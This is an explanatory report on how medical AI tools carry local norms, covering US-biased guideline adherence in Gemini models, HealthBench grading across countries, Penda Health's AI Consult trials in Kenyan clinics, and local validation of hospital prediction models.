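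Testing on more patients would not correct a label like Sepsis-3, which leaves out untreated patients. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors recognize and treat 90 in the first group but only 70 in the second. If the model flags 60% of the treated patients in each group and none of the untreated ones, its measured sensitivity will be 60% in both groups. Its true sensitivity would be 54% in the first group and 42% in the second, so the test would not show that the model misses more sepsis in the group where doctors also miss more.

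Researchers can look for such gaps by comparing the care of similar patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau et al., 2024) matched Black and White emergency patients at two US teaching hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, then compared how often each group had laboratory tests. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan et al., 2025) studied whether lactate testing of intensive care patients with sepsis varied by sex, language and race. But these patients all met the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the comparison could not include people whose sepsis went unrecognized.

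## Language models and US medical guidance

Watson for Oncology was trained at one New York hospital, and the first Epic Sepsis Model was trained on data from three health systems. General language models, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, are not trained at a particular hospital, so a doctor abroad cannot trace odd advice to one. They still learn medical norms, and Google's own tests suggest that Gemini follows American guidance more reliably than other countries' guidance.

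### Where the norms come from

A language model learns most of its medicine from text, so when documents disagree about who should take a statin, it is more likely to repeat the advice that appears most often. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained mostly on US medical text may default to US conventions.

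A Japanese experiment supports the idea that the mix of training text matters. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese open models with versions that other developers had trained further on Japanese text. The extra training raised the share of Japan-specific care criteria that a small model met by about 17 percentage points, but raised the share of all criteria it met by only about 10. A model four times the size gained 6 to 8 points on the Japanese criteria and at most 3 overall.

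Clinicians who grade a model's answers also influence its advice, since they tend to reward what would be good practice where they work. Many models search the web before answering. In Google's study, the model wrote several queries about the patient and read the top two results for each. These searches can find a local guideline, but they can also find an American or outdated one.

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that a commercial model gave different advice about how urgently to seek care for the same symptoms, depending on the language of the question. The model used the language as a clue to where the patient lived and applied that region's norms. Language is a poor clue, because a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires, as Bui and colleagues point out. The triage paper recommends that developers state the patient's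 location in the model's instructions.

Naming a country in the prompt can itself cause errors. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) describes a test on 156 people whom two models had correctly classified as having or not having chronic kidney disease. The researchers then added a country to the prompt and left the patient data unchanged. Some answers changed for people with the disease, but very few changed for people without it. Because every original answer was correct, each change was an error, and most of the errors must have been missed cases.

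### How two editions became 731 pairs

*BMJ Best Practice* is a reference work doctors consult for advice on particular conditions. Its US edition follows US guidelines. The international edition also draws on British, European and other guidelines, and for some topics relies mainly on British and European ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, used 82 topics on which the two editions give different advice.

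Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, compared the editions and listed differences that would change a doctor's decision, such as a diagnostic threshold, a first-choice drug, a maximum dose or a reason to operate. It excluded naming differences such as acetaminophen and paracetamol. In a separate step, the model checked each difference against both full texts and kept only those it rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance and clarity. For each remaining difference, it wrote a case about a fictional patient for whom the difference would be decisive. It set the case once in the US and once in a country such as the UK, and wrote a reference answer for each location. This produced 731 pairs.

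One pair is about a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and few other risk factors. QRISK3, a British calculator, puts her 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 4.5%. The US edition recommends a moderate-intensity statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. The international edition follows NICE, the body that writes England's guidelines, and recommends routinely offering a statin only when the risk is at least 10%. The correct plan is therefore to prescribe the drug in the US and to withhold it in the UK. The editions differ in their treatment thresholds, not in their assessment of how ill she is, as Pauker and Kassirer's formula would predict for health systems that weigh benefits and harms differently.

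Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded each plan against the reference answer for the patient's location. A plan got 4 points if it matched the reference or was equally acceptable, 3 for a minor deviation, 2 for a moderate one and 1 for a major one, such as a contraindicated drug. Adherence is the share of plans that got 4 points.

The team calibrated the grader on 200 plans that physicians had also rated, and the grader gave the same rating as the physicians on 89% of them. Physicians had given 79% of the plans full marks, so a grader that always gave full marks would have matched them that often. Corrected for chance, the agreement was respectable, with a kappa of about 0.67. But the physicians saw an early version of the grader's rating before giving their own, which may have increased agreement. All 200 plans were for cases from the US edition, so nobody has checked the grader against physicians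 on the paired cases.

### What the seven models did

Google tested seven Gemini models, from 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.8 Flash, and gave them each patient's country. Bergamaschi and colleagues report the averages in the last row of the table, and the other rows can be calculated from the changes they report.

| What the model had | US adherence | International adherence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
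| Patient's details and country | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| Web search as well | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The matching edition instead | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

All seven models did better on the US versions, but the 11.1-point gap may partly reflect harder international versions as well as American bias. The gap was still 5.4 points when models were given the right edition, which greatly reduces how much they need to know from training. Some of the remaining gap may come from models following US practice learned in training instead of the text, and some from international advice being more complicated to apply. Knowledge of US guidance probably explains at least half of the original gap.

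Web search raised international adherence by 4.2 points and lowered US adherence by 0.4, perhaps because the models' training already covered most of what a search would return about American practice. The matching edition raised international adherence by 18.9 points, more than four times as much as search. A single round of searching often missed the relevant document or returned competing US sources.

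The models sometimes used local terms while applying criteria more typical of the US. For a British patient, a model might mention National Health Service pathways, a 999 ambulance or Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid). This mixture is worse than obviously foreign advice, because the familiar terms give a British doctor less reason to check the criteria.

When the researchers supplied the wrong region's edition, adherence fell below the unaided level on both US and international cases. A separate set of 630 cases covered recent changes to US guidance. Under one of these changes, doctors should prescribe drugs for mild high blood pressure when a patient's 10-year cardiovascular risk reaches 7.5%, rather than 10%. On these cases, supplying the current edition raised adherence by 15 points, while supplying the outdated one lowered every model's adherence well below its unaided level.

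A hospital can therefore steer a model toward local practice by giving it the local guideline, but a system that retrieves another country's guideline may do more harm than one that retrieves nothing. How much of the guideline the model receives also matters. In Google's main test, on 3,200 ordinary US cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2% adherence with a short extract from the right section and 92.4% with the whole text, which contains many rules for other kinds of patients.

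The study also included nine primary care physicians, who wrote plans for 200 cases from the US edition and then revised them after seeing Gemini's advice. Their adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and on specialist cases it doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%. Like the general oncologists in New Jersey who moved toward Watson's options, they relied on the software most in the areas they knew least about. But one physician rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a blood test had confirmed the diagnosis.

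No group of physicians revised their plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The grading also rewards long, complete plans, whereas a busy doctor writes down the next few steps. Google did not repeat the exercise with international cases. If doctors outside the US were equally willing to revise, the software would improve many of their plans but also add some American criteria.

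### Limits of the Google study

The study treats one publisher's advice as correct, so a plan can count as a failure if it follows another respected guideline, or if it sensibly departs from the rules because the patient is frail and has several illnesses. Both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems, so the results offer little evidence about places with fewer tests and drugs, such as the Kenyan clinics that have tried a language model assistant.

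Gemini models also identified the differences between editions, created the patient scenarios, wrote the reference answers, produced the plans and graded them. Specialists did not review each scenario, so a misreading shared by all these models could go unnoticed. A Gemini grader may also score plans that resemble its own too highly, which would inflate scores in general. The effect on the gap between regions is less clear. If the grader is also biased toward US practice, it may have passed some US-style plans for British patients, and the true gap would then be larger than 11.1 points.

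Google tested only its smaller Flash and Flash Lite models. Its largest models and those of other companies may do better on international cases. The license for the BMJ texts prevents Google from releasing the scenarios, so others cannot use them to check.

### Guidelines from nine countries and regions

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) covers more of the world and more companies' models. It draws on 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organizations. Canada, the UK and Germany each supplied about a fifth of its 32,155 recommendations, and the US supplied 13%. For each recommendation, the researchers used software to generate a conversation in which a clinician applies it.

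The researchers showed a model each of these conversations in full and asked it to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. They also cut each one off just before the clinician's advice and checked whether the model would give the same advice.

| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
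| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are American, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are Chinese. The benchmark's eight models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so current ones probably do better. The low rates for naming the source matter here because, without the source, a doctor can't easily tell which country's standard a recommendation follows.

Most models were best at naming guidelines from the UK, the US and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on guidelines from most regions, but both beat GPT-5 on guidelines from mainland China. Tan and colleagues think Chinese developers may have optimized their models more for Chinese guidelines. This is some evidence that models recall their home country's documents best, but it is limited evidence about treatment, because Tan and colleagues report the reversal only for naming guidelines,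 not for the models' advice.

The last column is also an unreliable measure of how often a model gives bad advice. Only one recommendation counts as correct in each conversation, so a model fails if it gives another country's equally respectable advice. The grader, also a language model, could be too lenient. It once gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general when the guideline recommended a specific drug for a rare eye cancer.

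Reputable guidelines can differ even on a common disease. US guidelines on osteoporosis, for example, differ from those used in German-speaking countries. If doctors in Vienna and Boston asked a model how to assess the same patient and got the same answer, it would conflict with one doctor's local guideline.

Most multilingual medical tests for language models do not account for correct answers that differ between countries. Test makers usually translate the questions and keep the original answers, according to Bui and colleagues. Two such tests come from a Spanish licensing exam and treat Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates questions with one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those whose answer depends on the country, such as whom to screen for a disease.

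They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US whether a model should answer medical questions the same way in every language or adapt to the culture. Anthropologists preferred adaptation. The 170 medical professionals were divided, with a slight preference for adaptation in the US but not in Germany or Spain. However, the question was about language. A doctor could reasonably want two patients at one Berlin hospital to get the same answer in Turkish and German, while wanting different answers for Berlin and Ankara.

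### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI took a different approach to the problem of one country's norms with HealthBench, its test of medical answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries created it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese cases, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, typically 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

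To check the grading, OpenAI had some of the physicians judge whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4. OpenAI used a different measure and put agreement at 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grading model.

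The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. The criterion being judged explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case. Nationality could still matter, because a Brazilian and a German physician might be equally strict on average but disagree about a particular drug, and that disagreement would be part of the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare physicians by country.

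Much of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with nationality, though. In the *JHealthBench-L* study, pairs of physicians licensed in Japan agreed on only about 76% of verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Short questions often leave out context such as the patient's country.

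*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects what happens to patients, compared the physicians' criteria in the newer HealthBench Professional with guidelines. Of its 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. But support in a guideline does not make a criterion suitable for every country.

### HealthBench in India

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a sexual and reproductive health chatbot that a Mumbai charity runs on WhatsApp for women in a poor community. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions, and its scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly. Its advice on fish and breastfeeding lost marks because it did not match US guidance.

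Some of the mismatches were about cost. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, the chatbot said that government hospitals in India insert one for free and gave pharmacy prices in rupees. The criterion called for an answer about US insurance coverage, with a price in dollars.

Some of the lost marks were fair. The question about breastfeeding in public did not specify a country, so a general chatbot should mention that laws vary, even if a service for women in Mumbai does not need to. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day asked for medicines or home remedies. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, while the criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reasonably object to a chatbot naming prescription drugs without a consultation, but a doctor in any country might have wanted a more urgent answer.

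Dey and colleagues did not count how many low scores came from local differences, and the two reviewers who judged the answers were also co-authors. The paper's examples show that the problem exists, but not how large it is.

### HealthBench in Japan

Two Japanese studies tried to measure this mismatch. For *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated the benchmark's 5,000 conversations and used a Gemini model to assess which of them suited Japan. The model rated 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the grading criteria. One criterion on diet for a patient with diabetes required an answer to list foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, so a sensible answer that recommended tofu and natto lost the points. Another involved using a strong steroid solution without supervision, although the drug is available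 only on prescription in Japan.

The 39% figure probably overstates the problem. The counts for criteria add up to 5,000, one for each conversation, so the model seems to have judged each conversation's criteria as a set. One unsuitable criterion out of 11 could then have caused the whole set to be marked for changes. No physician checked the model's judgments.

In the 2026 study, a language model proposed Japanese versions of 79 conversations and their criteria, a specialist accepted or changed each proposal, and two other physicians reviewed the result. About a third of the final criteria (335 of 1,022) clearly reflected an adaptation to Japanese care, such as a different drug, guideline or insurance rule. That share may depend partly on the sample, which deliberately mixed cases that seemed to need few changes with others that seemed to need many.

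The researchers then graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' ranking stayed much the same. But when the researchers graded identical answers with both versions, 17.7% of verdicts changed on the criteria they had reworded or adapted, and 25.5% on those the language model had adapted to Japan. Some of these changes are noise, since grading the same answer twice with an unchanged criterion gave a different verdict 7.3% of the time.

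More than a third of the problems the team fixed during its checks were mistakes in the original HealthBench rather than foreign assumptions. In one conversation, one criterion awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication, and another deducted 10 points for the same advice.

Some of the foreign assumptions came from countries other than the US. In a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted ones. None of the 54 answers from the 18 models met the translated emergency-number criterion, while 48 met the Japanese version. HealthBench's physicians, who came from 60 countries, had written criteria for the patient in each conversation, so the criteria follow different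 local standards instead of one that works everywhere.

The ranking of models hardly changes, so this matters little for choosing between them. It matters much more to a developer who uses the individual criteria to improve a model, because training on the translated version would reward the model for giving Japanese patients with chest pain a Brazilian phone number.

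## A language model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried to adapt a general American language model to Kenyan practice through written instructions. Its assistant, AI Consult, checks clinicians' work during ordinary visits. Two large studies have compared clinicians with and without the tool, using data from real patients rather than written cases.

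Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and spent a fourth as a supervised intern. Clinical officers treat people of all ages, often with no senior doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system of reminders for common conditions. Penda introduced it alongside other efforts to improve care, and within a year adherence to guidelines there exceeded 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. But the reminders covered few conditions, so Penda turned to a language model.

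### A check that runs during the visit

The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in both studies runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key part of the electronic record and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It runs separate checks for the complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment.

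At the first check, the model receives little more than the patient's age, sex, vital signs and complaint. By the last check, it also has the notes, test results, diagnosis, prescriptions and referrals. It cannot question the patient, so it depends entirely on what the clinician has written.

The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the plan unchanged.

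In one visit, a 17-month-old child had diarrhea without dehydration, and a stool test found no parasites. The clinician prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites. A red alert advised against the metronidazole, and the clinician removed it.

### Fitting the model to Nairobi

Penda wrote instructions for GPT-4o instead of retraining it. The instructions for each check describe the setting, summarize relevant guidelines and give sample cases for each color. The treatment instructions refer to guidelines from Kenya's health ministry and the World Health Organization.

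The instructions about drugs list nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as suitable first choices for urinary infections in Kenya, but not co-trimoxazole, because of its role in managing tuberculosis. Another instruction explains that Zefcolin is a brand of cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic as its name might suggest.

Other instructions reflect what a small clinic can do. The model should not fault a clinician for omitting a test that only a larger facility offers, though it may suggest a referral. It should not expect a blood pressure reading for a child under 12, which makes sense because the clinics have no child-sized cuffs. It should also consider local diseases "without over-indexing on tropical diseases", presumably because a model told that the patient is in Kenya may suggest malaria too often.

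Penda also had to decide how serious a problem must be to justify a red alert. In early tests, the model raised too many of these alerts about gaps in patients' histories. Korom and colleagues concede that the missing details were reasonable to ask for, but clinicians would have had to document far more than they usually did, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda thus adapted the tool to local documentation habits as well as to local drugs and tests. The change probably stopped clinicians from ignoring the alerts, but it also meant accepting less detailed histories.

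Penda first ran the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier.

### Getting clinicians to respond

These changes were not enough to make clinicians act on the alerts. Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, which let it compare them with clinicians who had access. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert, counting alerts that clinicians without access would have seen.

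From March 2025, Penda got respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool. It also coached clinicians individually, showed them how they ranked against their peers, and urged them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

### The 2025 study

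From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics access to AI Consult. The study includes 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Its stated total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits on a five-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from March onward. Its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

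| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Clinicians with the tool made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

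Only the clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the study measured the effect of the software and the campaign together. In February, before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

The raters also saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. The share of visits with no recorded advice or follow-up plan fell from 63% to 55%, but some clinicians may have given the same advice as before and started writing it down. The share with an inappropriate drug fell from 59% to 52%. This second drop is harder to explain by better notes alone, though a prescription can look more appropriate when the notes give a reason for it.

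Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

One patient in each group died after a visit in which the model had produced red alerts. In the group without the tool, the clinician could not see the alerts. The death in the group with the tool came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

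### Whose standard the raters applied

An international panel of physicians judged the errors by its own idea of good care in a Kenyan clinic. Only 29 of its 108 members were from Kenya. OpenAI, which funded the study and employed several of its authors, chose the panel through the process it had used for HealthBench. OpenAI told the raters which tests and drugs the clinics had and asked them to consider local diseases and practice. Three physicians on the research team also agreed on sample ratings for the panel to follow.

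Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits and often disagreed about whether there was an error, with kappa ranging from 0.22 to 0.29. For treatment, they agreed in roughly 61% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Random disagreement affects both groups alike, so it is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

A preference shared by the raters and the model would be a bigger problem. If both disapproved of something that Kenyan clinicians do for good reason, a clinician who stopped doing it would appear to make fewer errors. Separate results for the Kenyan raters would help check for this, but Korom and colleagues do not report them.

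The model's instructions and the rating guide also overlapped in treating it as a fault if a clinician saw signs of anemia or malnutrition but did not list the diagnosis. This could have favored the tool, but it probably explains little of the improvement, because raters found a relevant additional diagnosis missing in 27% of visits in both groups.

### The later randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested what Bergamaschi and colleagues call "essentially the same system". From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and analyzed data from 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in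 Penda.

This time, six family physicians, all registered in Kenya and with at least 10 years' experience there, reviewed 2,000 visits. They rated records higher when the clinician had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. This is the best evidence that the earlier improvement did not simply reflect foreign raters' preferences.

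The Kenyan panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

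The adjusted result favors the tool although the raw rates do not, probably because the two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% in the other group. The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

Results for particular conditions were also less encouraging than the general ratings. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, the panel approved of the decision to give or withhold antibiotics in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without. The trial found no clear differences in malaria prescriptions or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition either. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per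 patient, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient.

### Why better plans may not have changed outcomes

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few changes to primary care halve the failure rate, and a smaller benefit would still be worth having at 4 cents a patient. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would take more than 50,000 patients, by the standard sample-size formula with the trial's allowance for clustering.

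Most patients also get better even when their treatment is imperfect. The 2025 panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the trial. Some of those errors cause harm that a two-week follow-up cannot detect. Needless antibiotics, for example, make bacteria more resistant. Other errors may have been harmless, or counted as errors only by a demanding standard.

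The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts on the first check, which suggests they learned from it. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice.

### How much the adaptation contributed

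Both studies compared the adapted tool with no tool, and they show that an adapted foreign model can improve clinicians' records and plans. Because neither study tested GPT-4o without Penda's instructions, they do not show how much of that improvement depended on the adaptation.

Clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs down was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the instructions, and between 4% and 7% in each later week. The revisions probably helped, but clinicians may also have grown used to the tool, and they rated only one response in eight.

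The tool's adaptation to Kenya was also incomplete. Of the 57 clinicians with access, 36 answered a survey. All 36 said the tool improved their care, but some wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely. One mentioned problems with meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and another wanted it to include more locally available drugs. A third got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

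Penda could test fairly cheaply whether its local instructions improve GPT-4o's advice. It could run the model on the same records with and without the instructions, keep the alerts hidden from the treating clinicians, and have Kenyan physicians judge both sets of alerts without knowing which was which. This would not show whether patients benefit.

Other clinics could copy the public instructions but would have to replace the local rules and set their own thresholds. They would also need electronic records and staff to coach clinicians. Penda already had regular audits and a long history of decision support, so a clinic with weaker care might gain more from the tool but find it harder to introduce. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer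 countries, where care already meets a high standard.

Comparable trials in low- and middle-income countries are scarce. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, but these also came from 16 Kenyan clinics and had no randomized comparison. The 2026 trial report cites other randomized trials of language models, including two of chatbots. One chatbot helps patients move from primary to specialist care, and the other is for primary care and was designed with local communities. Neither automatically checks a clinician's own decisions, so the trial evidence for that kind of tool in poorer countries still comes mainly from Penda.

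## Who has to test a tool where it is used

Penda Health tested AI Consult on its own patients, with money from OpenAI and the Gates Foundation. Most hospitals don't have such backers. When they buy a decision support tool, they can rely on tests from other hospitals or run a smaller test of their own.

### The case for repeated local tests

Ideally, a study of a model's effect on patients would follow its external validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that such studies are rare. External validation has therefore become the last check before hospitals start using a model.

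The sepsis models showed that a good result at one outside hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. Youssef and colleagues add that researchers often choose test records because they are available rather than because they resemble patient records at the hospitals that will use the model.

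They propose "recurring local validation" instead. A hospital first runs the model on its own past records, then silently on current patients. The data from this silent period can also help adjust the model. The hospital repeats the test regularly after switching the model on. Engineers who run machine learning systems in other industries already work this way.

Youssef's co-author Nigam Shah is the Stanford professor who had criticized how few doctors trained Watson. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Shah agreed that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone. But many models also learn from how a hospital operates. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

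Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that a model can be useful precisely because it is local. In their invented example, a large hospital builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious gut infection, and it helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner adopts the model and gets poor results, because the large hospital has a program to control antibiotic use and the rural one doesn't. The large hospital has no reason to stop using its model. The rural hospital can still copy how its partner prepared the data and trained and monitored the model, and apply the same method to its own records.

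These arguments show that a hospital should not treat external validation as proof that a model will work there. External validation is still useful, because a buyer needs some basis for choosing which model to try, and tests at many outside hospitals show how much the results vary. Youssef and colleagues expect too much of local validation when they write that it can robustly assess usefulness and fairness. A silent test cannot show whether alerts help patients, and a local label such as Sepsis-3 can leave out cases that local doctors miss.

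### What 5,000 visits can show

Small hospitals may lack both the staff and the patients for a good local test. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, names a lack of skills among clinicians and IT workers as a major factor. The shortage of patients is harder to fix. If 2% of emergency patients have sepsis, 5,000 visits yield only 100 cases.

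Suppose the model flags 60 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 735 of the 4,900 without it. The last column shows the range of true values reasonably compatible with each result.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Specificity | 85% | 84% to 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 6% to 10% |
| AUROC (assumed) | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

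The hospital learns a lot about false alarms but much less about missed cases. If it has 5,000 visits a year and tests the model for only three months, it will see about 25 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% could mean a true sensitivity anywhere from 41% to 77%. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, because if the true sensitivity fell from 60% to 45% between one year and the next, comparing the two years would detect the change only about 57% of the time.

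Retraining needs even more data. Mass General Brigham fitted the second Epic model to about 250,000 encounters. This hospital would take 50 years to collect that many. The hospital could still rescale the scores or choose its own cutoff.

Similar hospitals could pool their results. Ten hospitals of this size would have 1,000 cases a year, enough to estimate their average sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points, although the average could hide a failure at one of them. External validation is most valuable to small hospitals, which are least able to do it themselves, because it means they don't have to establish the model's performance from scratch. If tests elsewhere suggest a sensitivity of about 60% and a hospital finds 30% in its own 100 cases, it has good reason to switch the model off.

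### Which US hospitals test their models

The latest national figures on local testing come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their health records. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy on their own data, including 71% that had tested all or most of them. Another 15% did not know. The share that had tested all or most models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

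| Hospitals using predictive models | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Market-leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Other record vendors | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals are the least likely to test their predictive models, but only 37% of them used any, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. About 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of hospitals in systems therefore used models but did not report testing most of them. Since most hospitals belong to systems, most of the hospitals in this group do too.

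Hospitals may do less local testing than these figures suggest. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if only a sister hospital had tested the model. The first Epic model's performance varied widely within a single network, so a sister hospital's result could be misleading. Hospitals also reported their own testing, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half responded.

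*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the 2025 survey but covers adoption, not testing. That year, 69% of hospitals used predictive models, including tools outside the health record, and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes. Small rural hospitals with "critical access" status were less likely than others to use predictive models, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. Language models may therefore reach hospitals with little experience testing software.

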